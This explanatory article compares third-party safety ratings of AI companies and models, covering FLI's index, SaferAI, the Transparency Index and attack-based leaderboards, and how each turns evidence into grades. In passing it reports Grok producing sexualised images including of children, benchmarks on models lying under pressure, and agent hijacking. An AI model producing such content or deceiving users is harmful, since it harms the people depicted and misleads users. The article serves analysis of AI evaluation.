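# Third-party safety ratings of AI models: grades from public data and grades from the rater's own tests

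## What is a third-party safety rating, and what does it grade?

A third-party safety rating is a grade, score or rank that an outside body publishes about an AI developer or one of its models. Buyers, insurers, regulators and journalists use these ratings because few of them can examine the models or the companies themselves.

Two ratings appeared in July 2026. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave nine AI companies letter grades. Seven experts assigned the grades after reviewing company documents, press reports, benchmark results and answers to a survey. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, ranked four models by what an attacker would have to spend to defeat their safeguards, based on attacks FAR.AI made with its own toolkit. A safeguard is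 any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its inputs and outputs.

The two ratings measure different things, though a reader could easily confuse them because both rank well-known names. FLI's experts can give a company credit for its whistleblowing policy, which FAR.AI's dollar figure can't reflect.

### Ratings, benchmark scores, certificates and audits

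The rater, the body that issues the rating, is neither the developer nor the developer's customer. It chooses indicators (the individual questions or measures it scores), gathers evidence on each, and turns that evidence into a verdict. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) traces the first such outside assessment of AI companies to about 2023. That assessment used a rubric based on the European Parliament's proposal for the EU AI Act. According to the paper, later efforts use the same method but differ in where the indicators come from, how raters produce the scores, and how publishing the results is meant to bring about change. In all of them, raters can see little of what companies do internally.

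A benchmark score is narrower than a safety rating, since it is the result of one standard test. For example, *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the engineering consortium MLCommons, introduces a test of how well AI systems resist jailbreaks (deliberate efforts to get past their safeguards). The test's main output is a single metric, the "Resilience Gap". On another benchmark, FORTRESS, Scale AI reports two numbers per model, one for its propensity to produce harmful content and one for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

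Turning scores into a rating requires deciding which scores count and what level is good. Scale AI ranks models by the risk score and puts the other score in brackets, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that counts both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Cisco, the networking and security company, labels scores of 85% and above "Excellent" and scores below 50% "Poor" on its model leaderboard. The line between a benchmark and a rating is not sharp (FAR.AI calls its own leaderboard a benchmark), but a published ranking that shows readers which models to worry about is in effect a rating.

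A certificate is stronger than a rating because its issuer vouches that a product meets a fixed standard, and AI safeguards have no settled standard. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the policy institute GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or how they compare across models and deployments. FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, but only as a floor, and it stresses that even the best results in its tests are "not a certificate of safety". eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise says that FLI's scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs in production. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* is a rating despite its name. It is a table of letter grades for 17 models, and EuroSafeAI describes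 the scores as indicative and the data as preliminary.

An audit requires more access than most other third-party assessments. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors would see model internals, training processes and governance records, and would interview staff. The paper observes that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products. FLI's index relies mainly on public information, while a ranking based on attacks against commercially available models relies on publicly accessible products.

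The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says its members engage outside assessors to confirm the developer's own evaluations, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. The developer decides when to involve the assessors and how deeply they examine the model. A rater needs no invitation to grade a company and publishes whether or not the company likes the result, but it mostly sees only what any outsider can see. FLI's survey is a partial exception because it asks companies for information they have not yet published, and five of the nine companies answered.

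### Three meanings of "first party"

In auditing, the first party is the organisation being examined, the second is its customer, and the third is somebody independent of both. Some researchers on AI evaluation follow this usage. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) distinguishes first-party reporting, which developers do on their own models, from third-party evaluation by others.

People who compare hosting services use "first-party" to describe the developer's own endpoint, as opposed to that of a cloud company running the same model. An endpoint is the network address through which a program sends requests to a hosted model. In discussions of safety ratings, "first-party" can also describe evidence that the rater generated itself. So a "first-party test" of an OpenAI model might be a test by OpenAI, by anyone using OpenAI's endpoint, or by the rater.

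From here on, a first-party probe is a test that the rater itself runs on a model. Developer self-report is what a developer says about its own models or practices, even if auditors use another term for it. A public-data grade is a grade based on evidence the rater collected but did not produce, such as company documents, other people's test results, press reports and survey answers.

### Who produced the evidence, and what kind of evidence it is

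Who produced a piece of evidence is a separate question from whether it consists of statements or test results. The name "public-data grade" blurs the two because it suggests a grade for paperwork, with all testing left to raters who run probes.

| | Statements | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Produced by others | Safety policies, survey answers, press reports | A university's benchmark results; a developer's figures from its own tests |
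| Produced by the rater | Notes from an inspection or a staff interview | First-party probes |

A public-data grade can use anything in the upper row, including test results. Four of FLI's 37 indicators consist of benchmark results from elsewhere: two benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project, TrustLLM, and a set from the Center for AI Safety. A company's grade therefore depends partly on how its models behaved in tests that other people ran.

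Developer self-reports also fall in both columns. The clearest case is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. It can include statements, such as the description of a filter, and test results, such as the percentage of dangerous questions that the model refused, but both are the developer's word. FLI concedes that it cannot independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, so a grade based on test results may be no more independent than one based on policy documents.

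The lower left cell is nearly empty for today's ratings. A rater could fill it with a record of what its staff saw and heard inside a company, but they would need the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have.

Some raters combine their own tests and public documents in a single grade. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025), written by the chair of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI safety initiative, describes an A-to-F grade for each of more than 40 models. The raters put over 1,000 reliability prompts and over 200 adversarial prompts to each model. They also review its model card, and they check published data sources, training disclosures and licence terms for a sub-rating on transparency. Readers can't tell from the overall letter whether a model lost marks for bad behaviour or for poor documentation, but they can tell at least roughly from the six sub-ratings.

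It also matters who ran a test, which may not be who wrote it. Artificial Analysis combines four public evaluations with one of its own design. A rater that runs a public benchmark on a model is doing a first-party probe, even if a university wrote every question. If it instead copies the university's published score for that model, it is using public data. The two scores may well be identical, but the rater knows firsthand which model was queried, and with what settings, only if it ran the test itself.

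### A company, a model version or a deployed system

Raters also differ in whether they grade a company, a particular version of a model, or a deployed system, and a rating's name is little help in telling which. A deployed system is the model as users encounter it, with its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), filters, tools and account rules.

FLI grades companies, so its indicators cover governance, lobbying and military contracts as well as models. Other raters grade one aspect of a company. SaferAI, a research nonprofit, ranks the safety frameworks in which companies publish their plans for handling severe risks. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers' disclosures on 100 indicators for its Foundation Model Transparency Index. The center's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a zero for disclosing nothing about the instructions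 it issues to the people who write its training data. The zero reflects only the lack of disclosure, so the instructions themselves could be excellent.

Two ratings can give the same company different grades simply because they grade different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that grades companies' wider efforts to avert catastrophic risks, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. According to the paper, the assessments complement each other because they measure different dimensions of safety practice. That seems right, and Meta's one-point lead in the framework scores is too small to matter much. But a buyer who sees only "Meta, 21%" can't tell that the score is for a document, the company's safety framework.

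Grades for model versions are easier to interpret but go out of date faster, since a new version may not behave like the previous one. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety startup Gray Swan, has a separate report for each of 78 model releases. Cisco tests models in their base configuration, with no additional guardrails. This is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't show how a product behaves once a bank or hospital adds its own filters.

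FAR.AI's ranking grades something between a model version and a deployed system. Its definition of safeguards covers refusal training, which is part of the model. It also covers protections the developer builds around the model, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning. It does not cover anything a business customer later adds or removes. eWEEK concludes that a strong governance or disclosure score does not show buyers of AI products how a model will resist attacks in a specific deployment.

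The opposite mistake is also possible. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They give the example of a company's internal use of AI systems, which a model test misses and which can cause harm even if the developer never releases the model.

Open-weight models complicate safety ratings because anyone can download, run and alter them. Each host may therefore deploy a different system, and the filters on the developer's own servers are not included in the download. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that a third party hosting such a model would want to know that reasonable alignment is built in by default, according to iAfrica. Testing the model without the developer's filters comes close to answering that question. It is less clear how well company grades apply to open-weight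 developers. Mistral, a French developer of open models, finished last in FLI's index and responded that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is reasonable to some extent for indicators that assume control over a hosted service, such as monitoring. It is much weaker against FLI's complaint that Mistral has no full published safety framework, because a company can write one whether or not it releases its models' weights.

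### The main ratings

The table lists the ratings above, plus F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, ranks models on them each month.

| Rater | Object graded | Evidence | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Company | Public documents, others' benchmark results, press reports, survey answers | July 2026 |
| SaferAI | Company's published safety framework | Framework documents | July 2026 |
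| Stanford CRFM | Company's disclosures | Information from the developer | December 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch | Company | Public material, including model cards and safety research | September 2025 |
| FAR.AI | Model with its developer's safeguards | First-party probes | July 2026 |
| Gray Swan | Model version | First-party probes with unpublished test items | December 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis | Model version | Four public evaluations and one of its own | December 2026 |
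| RiskRubric.ai | Model version | First-party probes and reviews of model cards | Launched August 2025, monthly updates |
| Cisco | Model version, without added guardrails | First-party probes | Running leaderboard |
| F5 Labs | Model version | First-party probes | Monthly leaderboard |
| EuroSafeAI | Model version | First-party probes | Early 2026 |

A rating's evidence can be older than its edition date suggests. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July grades exclude evidence from after 3 June 2026, and FLI still listed that edition as current in early December. Gray Swan's newest reports at that time covered models from mid-November.

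An outside body can still have interests in the field. Cisco and F5 sell security products. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but iAfrica reports that Gray Swan is releasing 12 new safety benchmarks developed with Nvidia, whose open models it grades.

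## How is a grade made from public data?

A rater working from public data decides which companies to cover, what to look for and where to look. It then turns the documents it finds into a grade, and raters differ most in this step. FLI gives its evidence to a panel of experts and averages their letter grades. SaferAI scores each company's safety framework against a checklist in which every item has a fixed weight. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index counts how many of 100 pieces of information a company discloses.

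### FLI: a panel of experts

The Summer 2026 index is FLI's fourth. FLI chose the nine companies by looking at a public leaderboard of AI models on 11 April 2026, whether each company was still investing in frontier systems, and regional balance. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

The 37 indicators fall into six domains. FLI kept 35 from the Winter 2025 edition and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. Its staff then searched the public record. On 20 April they also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protection and financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. xAI did not, though it had answered the previous survey.

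The staff put their findings in a grading sheet for each domain, which lists the facts about every company under each indicator. The sheets also summarise relevant law in China, the EU and several US states. Chinese regulators work through binding rules and official standards, so the summaries are meant to keep reviewers from marking down a Chinese company for lacking the voluntary pledges common in America. FLI presents the summaries as context and lets reviewers decide how to use them.

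On 3 June, the evidence cut-off, the sheets went to seven reviewers. Most are professors of machine learning or specialists in AI governance, and all volunteered. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise, giving every company one letter per domain. The sheets define each letter in absolute terms, so all nine companies could in principle get an A. In Risk Assessment, for example, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment.

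FLI set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so when grading Information Sharing, one reviewer could treat publishing the system prompt as decisive and signing a voluntary code as nearly worthless, while another could do the reverse.

The rest is arithmetic. FLI uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3, and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores. FLI's results were as follows:

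| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
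| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential Safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, was the weakest domain. Reviewers found no explicit strategy even at the three leading companies, which scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. In Safety Frameworks, reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping earlier pledges to pause development if risks grew too high. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework. Meta's overall grade rose from the previous edition, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

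### How Anthropic got a C+

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55. The published score is 2.66.

The gap arises because FLI averages the domain scores before rounding them to letters. FLI seems to round down. Anthropic got a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), and all nine overall grades on the scorecard fit the same rule. (The text of the report calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in one place, but the scorecard gives it a C, which is consistent with rounding down.) If FLI rounds the domain scores the same way, Anthropic's true average could be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90.

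Ranking companies by their letter grades is misleading because of the same effect. Z.ai's letter grades average 0.57 and Alibaba Cloud's average 0.68, but Z.ai is ahead by 0.01 points in the published scores.

Recalculating the overall score without one domain shows how much the grade depends on that domain. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is the average of six domain scores, so they total about 15.96. Subtracting one domain's score and dividing by five gives the average without it. Because each domain's letter grade stands for a range of scores, the result is also a range.

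| Domain left out | Anthropic's grade in it | Score on the other five | Overall letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | C+ | 2.65–2.73 | C+ or B- |
| Current Harms | B- | 2.59–2.65 | C+ |
| Safety Frameworks | B- | 2.59–2.65 | C+ |
| Existential Safety | D+ | 2.85–2.93 | B- |
| Governance | B | 2.53–2.59 | C+ |
| Information Sharing | B+ | 2.45–2.53 | C+ |

Anthropic ranks first whichever domain is left out. Its grade would be a B- if a reader left out existential safety as too speculative to grade, and a D+ if the reader cared about little else.

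Among the lower-ranked companies, a single domain can change the order. If the Current Harms domain were left out, xAI would score between 0.64 and 0.78, roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and might no longer get an F.

A single reviewer can also change a company's overall grade. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. If three reviewers graded a domain and one of them had marked Anthropic a full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by about 0.06, enough for a B-. If all seven graded that domain, the same change would have added only 0.02. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed. The finding that no company scored above a C+, which made headlines, is less solid than the ranking of the top three.

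### Other people's test results in FLI's grades

FLI takes four indicators from other people's benchmarks, all of them among the nine indicators under Current Harms. HELM Safety combines five tests on subjects such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench, also part of HELM, measures how often a model appropriately refuses 5,694 prompts across 314 risk categories. TrustLLM uses more than 30 datasets to score truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness. The Center for AI Safety's set has six benchmarks, including one on whether a model lies under pressure and one on whether attackers can hijack an AI agent.

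FLI copied the published scores onto the grading sheet in May 2026 but has no formula for converting them into a letter grade. Reviewers saw the scores alongside the evidence on watermarking, user privacy, fine-tuning, safety incidents and military work, and graded the domain as a whole.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (maximum 1) | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
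| AIR-Bench (maximum 1) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| TrustLLM (maximum 1) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 34.8 | 57.7 | 47.1 | 54.5 |
| Grade for Current Harms | B- | C | F | C- |

xAI matched Google DeepMind on three of the benchmarks and beat it on the fourth. Google DeepMind still got a C and xAI an F, so the difference must come from the other five indicators. Reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images on a mass scale, including images of children. Google DeepMind's record was not clean either, since its sheet listed lawsuits over users' suicides, but the panel evidently thought xAI's was worse. FLI describes benchmark performance as a floor, and one reviewer said that passing such tests amounts to "basic functionality".

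Copying published results also means copying their flaws. On the HELM Safety sheet, Google's Gemini model has a score of 0.00 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The sheet gives the model an average of 0.87, but that covers only its other four results. With the zero included, the average is 0.70, close to Mistral's 0.67. Leaving the zero out may be right, because a score of exactly zero on a test that requires an exact match could mean that Gemini answered in a format the scoring program didn't accept. But a reviewer who read only the average would not have known that a result was left out.

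The sheets also mix model versions. Z.ai's benchmark scores are for GLM 5.1, but its Risk Assessment evidence is for GLM 5. xAI's scores are for Grok 4.3 and its Risk Assessment evidence is for Grok 4.1. Meta's model had no result on any of the four benchmarks, so reviewers had to grade the company on the remaining evidence.

### SaferAI: a weighted checklist

SaferAI reads nothing but the companies' safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* sets out how it turns the text into a percentage. The 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they belong to four dimensions that each count for a quarter of the total:

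- risk identification, or how the company finds and models possible harms
- risk analysis and evaluation, or how it decides what level of risk is too high
- risk treatment, or what it will do to reduce risk
- risk governance, or who decides and who checks

One criterion under risk analysis and evaluation is that the company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, at least in qualitative terms. Raters use a checklist to see whether the framework states a tolerance for each type of risk. The tolerance could be a number, such as the amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or the number of deaths from biological weapons, or a description of a scenario.

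A researcher compares the framework with the checklist and picks one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 10% means the framework barely mentions the point, 25% means it partially addresses it, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Vague wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

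Each criterion's score is then multiplied by its weight and added to the others in the dimension. The overall score is the plain average of the four dimensions:

overall score = ¼ × (identification + analysis + treatment + governance)

Suppose a criterion made up a tenth of a dimension that counted for a quarter of the overall score, and a company scored 25% on it. The criterion would contribute 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.25, or about 0.6 of a percentage point, to the company's overall score. Raising the criterion score to 75% would add another 1.25 points. That is a small gain for what might be a major policy change, but the median company scored only 18% overall.

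For some criteria, SaferAI accepts different ways of meeting the same goal and counts the better one. For example, a framework can get full marks without committing the company to strong internal evaluations if it commits the company to obtaining strong evaluations from third parties.

Meta's scores illustrate the later steps. Meta got 41% for risk modelling, the highest of the twelve, because its framework describes specific threat scenarios and how they could come about. Weaker marks in the other parts of risk identification brought its score for that dimension down to 23%. It scored 27%, 20% and 15% on the other three dimensions, so its overall score was 21%.

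SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Cohere came last with 8%. SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision that any of the twelve had written for each criterion. This suggests that much of the shortfall is not due to the immaturity of the field.

The exact order depends on weighting the dimensions equally. Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score, which was 49% to OpenAI's 35%. OpenAI averages about 33% on the other three dimensions, compared with about 29% for Anthropic. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind would also disappear if risk treatment counted double.

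A high score means that a framework contains the right kinds of commitments, but those commitments may still be poor. SaferAI acknowledges that a company could score well for defining clear danger thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which finished third.

SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. It later narrowed them to frameworks, partly because companies that publish a lot had an advantage. By July 2025 it was using 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, according to FLI, so the percentages in the paper are no longer the latest. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its framework that the company replaced in February 2026.

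For the Safety Frameworks domain, FLI uses SaferAI's list of indicators and some of its evidence, but its own reviewers do the grading. They gave Anthropic a B-, which sounds much better than the 34% it got from SaferAI. They also placed Google DeepMind slightly above Meta, while SaferAI ranked Meta higher. Some of these differences could be due to newer frameworks, since several companies revised theirs before FLI's cut-off. The scales also differ. SaferAI measures companies against an ideal it calls aspirational, so its percentages aren't equivalent to school marks.

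### The Foundation Model Transparency Index: counting disclosures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and its distribution and effects on society. Each has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory answer. A company's score out of 100 is the number of indicators it satisfies.

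This measures how open a company is. For each way of acquiring training data, such as licensing it or generating it artificially, one indicator gives the company a point for naming its five main sources, whether or not it should have used them. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that training had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It would have earned the same credit for disclosing a figure ten times as high.

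Some of the indicators concern safety, but these also reward only what a company discloses about its risks, mitigations and evaluations. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Neither FLI's index nor SaferAI's rating of twelve companies includes IBM, so they can't show whether its safety practices are as good as its disclosures.

The companies averaged 41. Wan and colleagues divide them into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which all sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba release their models' weights but averaged only 30, so releasing weights did not guarantee openness about how a company made its model.

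Gaps in what companies disclose matter for every rating that relies on the companies' own test results. Companies tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. None of the 13 companies adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests. A model that has seen the questions in advance may look safer or more capable than it is.

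The index has appeared three times, and its average has gone up and down sharply:

| Edition | Indicators | Companies scored | Who supplied the information | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Original 100 | 10 | The index team, from public sources | 37 |
| May 2024 | Original 100 | 14 | The companies, in reports to the team | 58 |
| December 2025 | Revised 100 | 13 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six | 41 |

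The average score rose in 2024 and fell in 2025, but the procedure also changed each time, so the scores alone don't show that AI companies became more open and then less open. In 2024 the team began asking companies for reports, and companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This made the companies more open, but part of the rise was due to the team asking. In 2025 the team rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed exactly what it had before could lose points. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria just before it reports the fall in the average.

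The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% of those approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The CRFM team wrote the reports for the other companies it scored, with help from an AI agent that searched for information people had missed. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. Anthropic and Mistral both submitted reports in 2024, but the team wrote theirs in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only 5, so participation can't fully explain the changes in score.

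Comparing only the nine companies that the index scored in both 2024 and 2025 removes the effect of changes in which companies were scored. Seven of them scored lower in 2025, and two, IBM and Writer, scored higher. Meta fell from 60 to 31. The most convincing evidence of a real decline comes from single items, where the change of rubric makes no difference. For instance, AI21 Labs gave figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. Cases like this show that some companies became less open, but the 17-point fall in the average is a poor measure of how much.

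### Discretion or fixed weights?

FLI's grading of xAI shows why reviewer discretion is useful. xAI matched or beat Google DeepMind on four of the nine Current Harms indicators. If all nine had counted equally, those four would have helped xAI just as much however bad the reports about Grok were. With discretion, reviewers were free to decide that the Grok images outweighed the benchmarks.

Experts can also notice when a good written policy means little in practice. FLI's reviewers thought the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but they marked the company down because it had actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. A fixed rubric can include an item for a company's track record, as FLI's list of indicators does, but its designers can't specify in advance how far a bad record should discount a good policy. Fixed weights have the same problem with danger thresholds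 that are clearly defined but far too high, which SaferAI worries about.

Fixed weights let other people check the result. SaferAI publishes the quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 scores. Anyone who thinks a score is too harsh can change it and recalculate the total, and a company can see exactly which missing commitments lowered its score. FLI's reviewers also make recommendations, but they can't tell OpenAI how much following those recommendations would raise its grade.

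Fixed weights also make changes over time easier to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between FLI's last two editions. Its practices may have worsened, but the two new indicators may also have lowered its grade, returning reviewers may have become stricter, or Robert Trager, the panel's one new member, may grade more harshly than his colleagues. With a fixed checklist, a rater can trace a lower score to a passage that a company deleted or weakened. This advantage is lost when the checklist changes, as happened with the Transparency Index in 2025.

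A rating with fixed weights still depends on judgement. SaferAI chose its weights based on its own view of what matters. Its researchers must also decide whether a paragraph is worth 25% or 50%, and SaferAI accepts that reasonable evaluators might disagree. Counting every item equally is also a choice. The Transparency Index has twelve indicators on acquiring data and three on processing it, so acquiring data counts four times as much as processing it.

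FLI gives each of its six domains a fixed weight of one sixth of the overall grade. Existential Safety has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so an indicator counts for about 4% of the overall grade on average in the first domain and less than 2% in the second. Reviewers cannot change the domain weights, although these affect Anthropic's grade more than most disagreements between reviewers would.

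Fixed weights seem clearly better for telling a company what to fix or for tracking it from year to year. Discretion is more useful when something happens that the checklist does not cover. FLI could keep its reviewers' discretion and still let readers check more of the result by publishing each reviewer's grades anonymously. Its grading sheets have a box where reviewers can explain how they weighted the indicators, so FLI may already have some of their reasoning.

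## How should evidence from different sources be weighted?

A rater can sort kinds of sources into tiers, which determine how much weight each kind of evidence gets in a grade. With tiers, the rater doesn't have to decide each time whether a university's test outweighs a company's blog post. Companies can also see in advance that publishing more blog posts won't raise their grades much.

No AI safety rating appears to publish numerical tiers. The closest equivalent is the weights RiskRubric.ai gives its sub-ratings. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) lists the original weights as 25% for security, 20% each for reliability and privacy, 15% each for safety and transparency, and 5% for reputation. These weights apply to subjects rather than kinds of evidence, but some subjects depend on one kind. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), which runs the rating, attacks models to score their security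 and looks at their history to score their reputation. Transparency depends largely on documents. Documents and track record therefore made up about 20% of the grade, and tests about 80%. In June 2026 the Alliance announced that it would drop reputation, which mixed up a vendor's record with a model's behaviour, and add a sub-rating on whether a system stays within its scope. If the new sub-rating also uses tests, tests will make up 84% of the grade.

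FLI ranks sources only implicitly. Its staff prefer companies' own documents to secondary reporting wherever possible, and they use investigative journalism for practices that companies haven't disclosed. They label survey answers on the grading sheets but let each reviewer decide how much to believe them.

### A ladder that depends on the claim

The rows run from the strongest source to the weakest for the claim that a model resists misuse. The other two columns show verdicts on the same sources for different claims. The verdicts are illustrative, not any rater's policy.

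| Source | "The model resists misuse" | "The company has promised to pause at a danger threshold" | "The company silenced a critic on its staff" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's own test | Strong | No use | No use |
| An independent published test | Strong, if it covers the same version | No use | No use |
| An outside test that the developer paid for or arranged | Moderate | No use | No use |
| System card | Weak for a pass, strong for a failure | Strong | Weak |
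| Survey answer | Weak | Strong | Weak for a denial, strong for an admission |
| Press report | Weak, unless it cites a test | Moderate | Often the best there is |
| Marketing claim | Almost none | Moderate | No use |

FLI is right to prefer company documents as evidence of the promise to pause. A company's safety framework is the best source for what the company has promised, and is more exact than any newspaper's summary. But the company is also the least independent source on whether it keeps the promise. The people who know most about what happens inside a company usually work there, so a rater often has to choose between an independent source and a well-informed one.

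On some subjects, a rater would know very little without developers' self-reports. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* compares 186 reports that developers published when they released models with 248 later sources, most of them independent. The independent sources covered bias and harmful content more broadly and more rigorously, but only developers could report with authority on where their training data came from, what their models cost, or how content moderators worked. In interviews, developers indicated that such disclosures get low priority unless they help a product sell or a rule requires them.

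A company's statement deserves more weight than usual when it hurts the company. For example, OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent its admission to FLI that outside safety tests of its model finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

### Rating the source and the item separately

Intelligence services have long rated sources and the information they provide on separate scales. Under the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the Second World War and NATO countries later adopted, a letter rates the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). A number rates the credibility of the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 mean that the analyst can't judge, so they don't count as low ratings.

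The code would help distinguish between survey answers, which all have the same rank on the ladder above. In late 2025, xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned outside testing but didn't name the testers. An analyst might give xAI a C as a source, but the claim would get a 6, because nobody outside could ask the testers whether it was true. OpenAI named its testers in the 2026 survey, and any of them could have publicly contradicted it, so its claim is more credible even to a reader who trusts the two companies equally.

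The code also separates a company's general record from a specific result. This helps when a developer with an excellent record publishes an implausible number, or when three universities have reproduced a result from a developer with a poor record. In practice, analysts tend to give matching letters and numbers, so a rater that adopted the code would have to watch for that.

### Who paid the outside tester?

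The term "outside test" covers many arrangements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) separates contractors, whom it calls second parties, from third-party evaluators, who have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Even third parties need access to the model and, according to the report, the developer's permission.

FLI asked companies about these ties in its 2026 survey. It asked whether each company had commissioned independent organisations (those with no financial or governance ties to it) to test its most capable public model before release (Question 17), and asked the company to describe each tester's independence (Question 18). FLI wanted to record all outside testing and judge its independence separately.

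OpenAI listed three testers as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependency on it: the British and American government institutes for AI testing, and METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do autonomously. Its list of testers without governance ties added Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, so OpenAI probably has some financial tie to those three, though it didn't say what. It gives credits for using its models to testers that need them, but doesn't regard the credits as a financial incentive. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, which both publish their own ratings, are on none of these lists, although OpenAI said they had tested its safeguards by attacking them.

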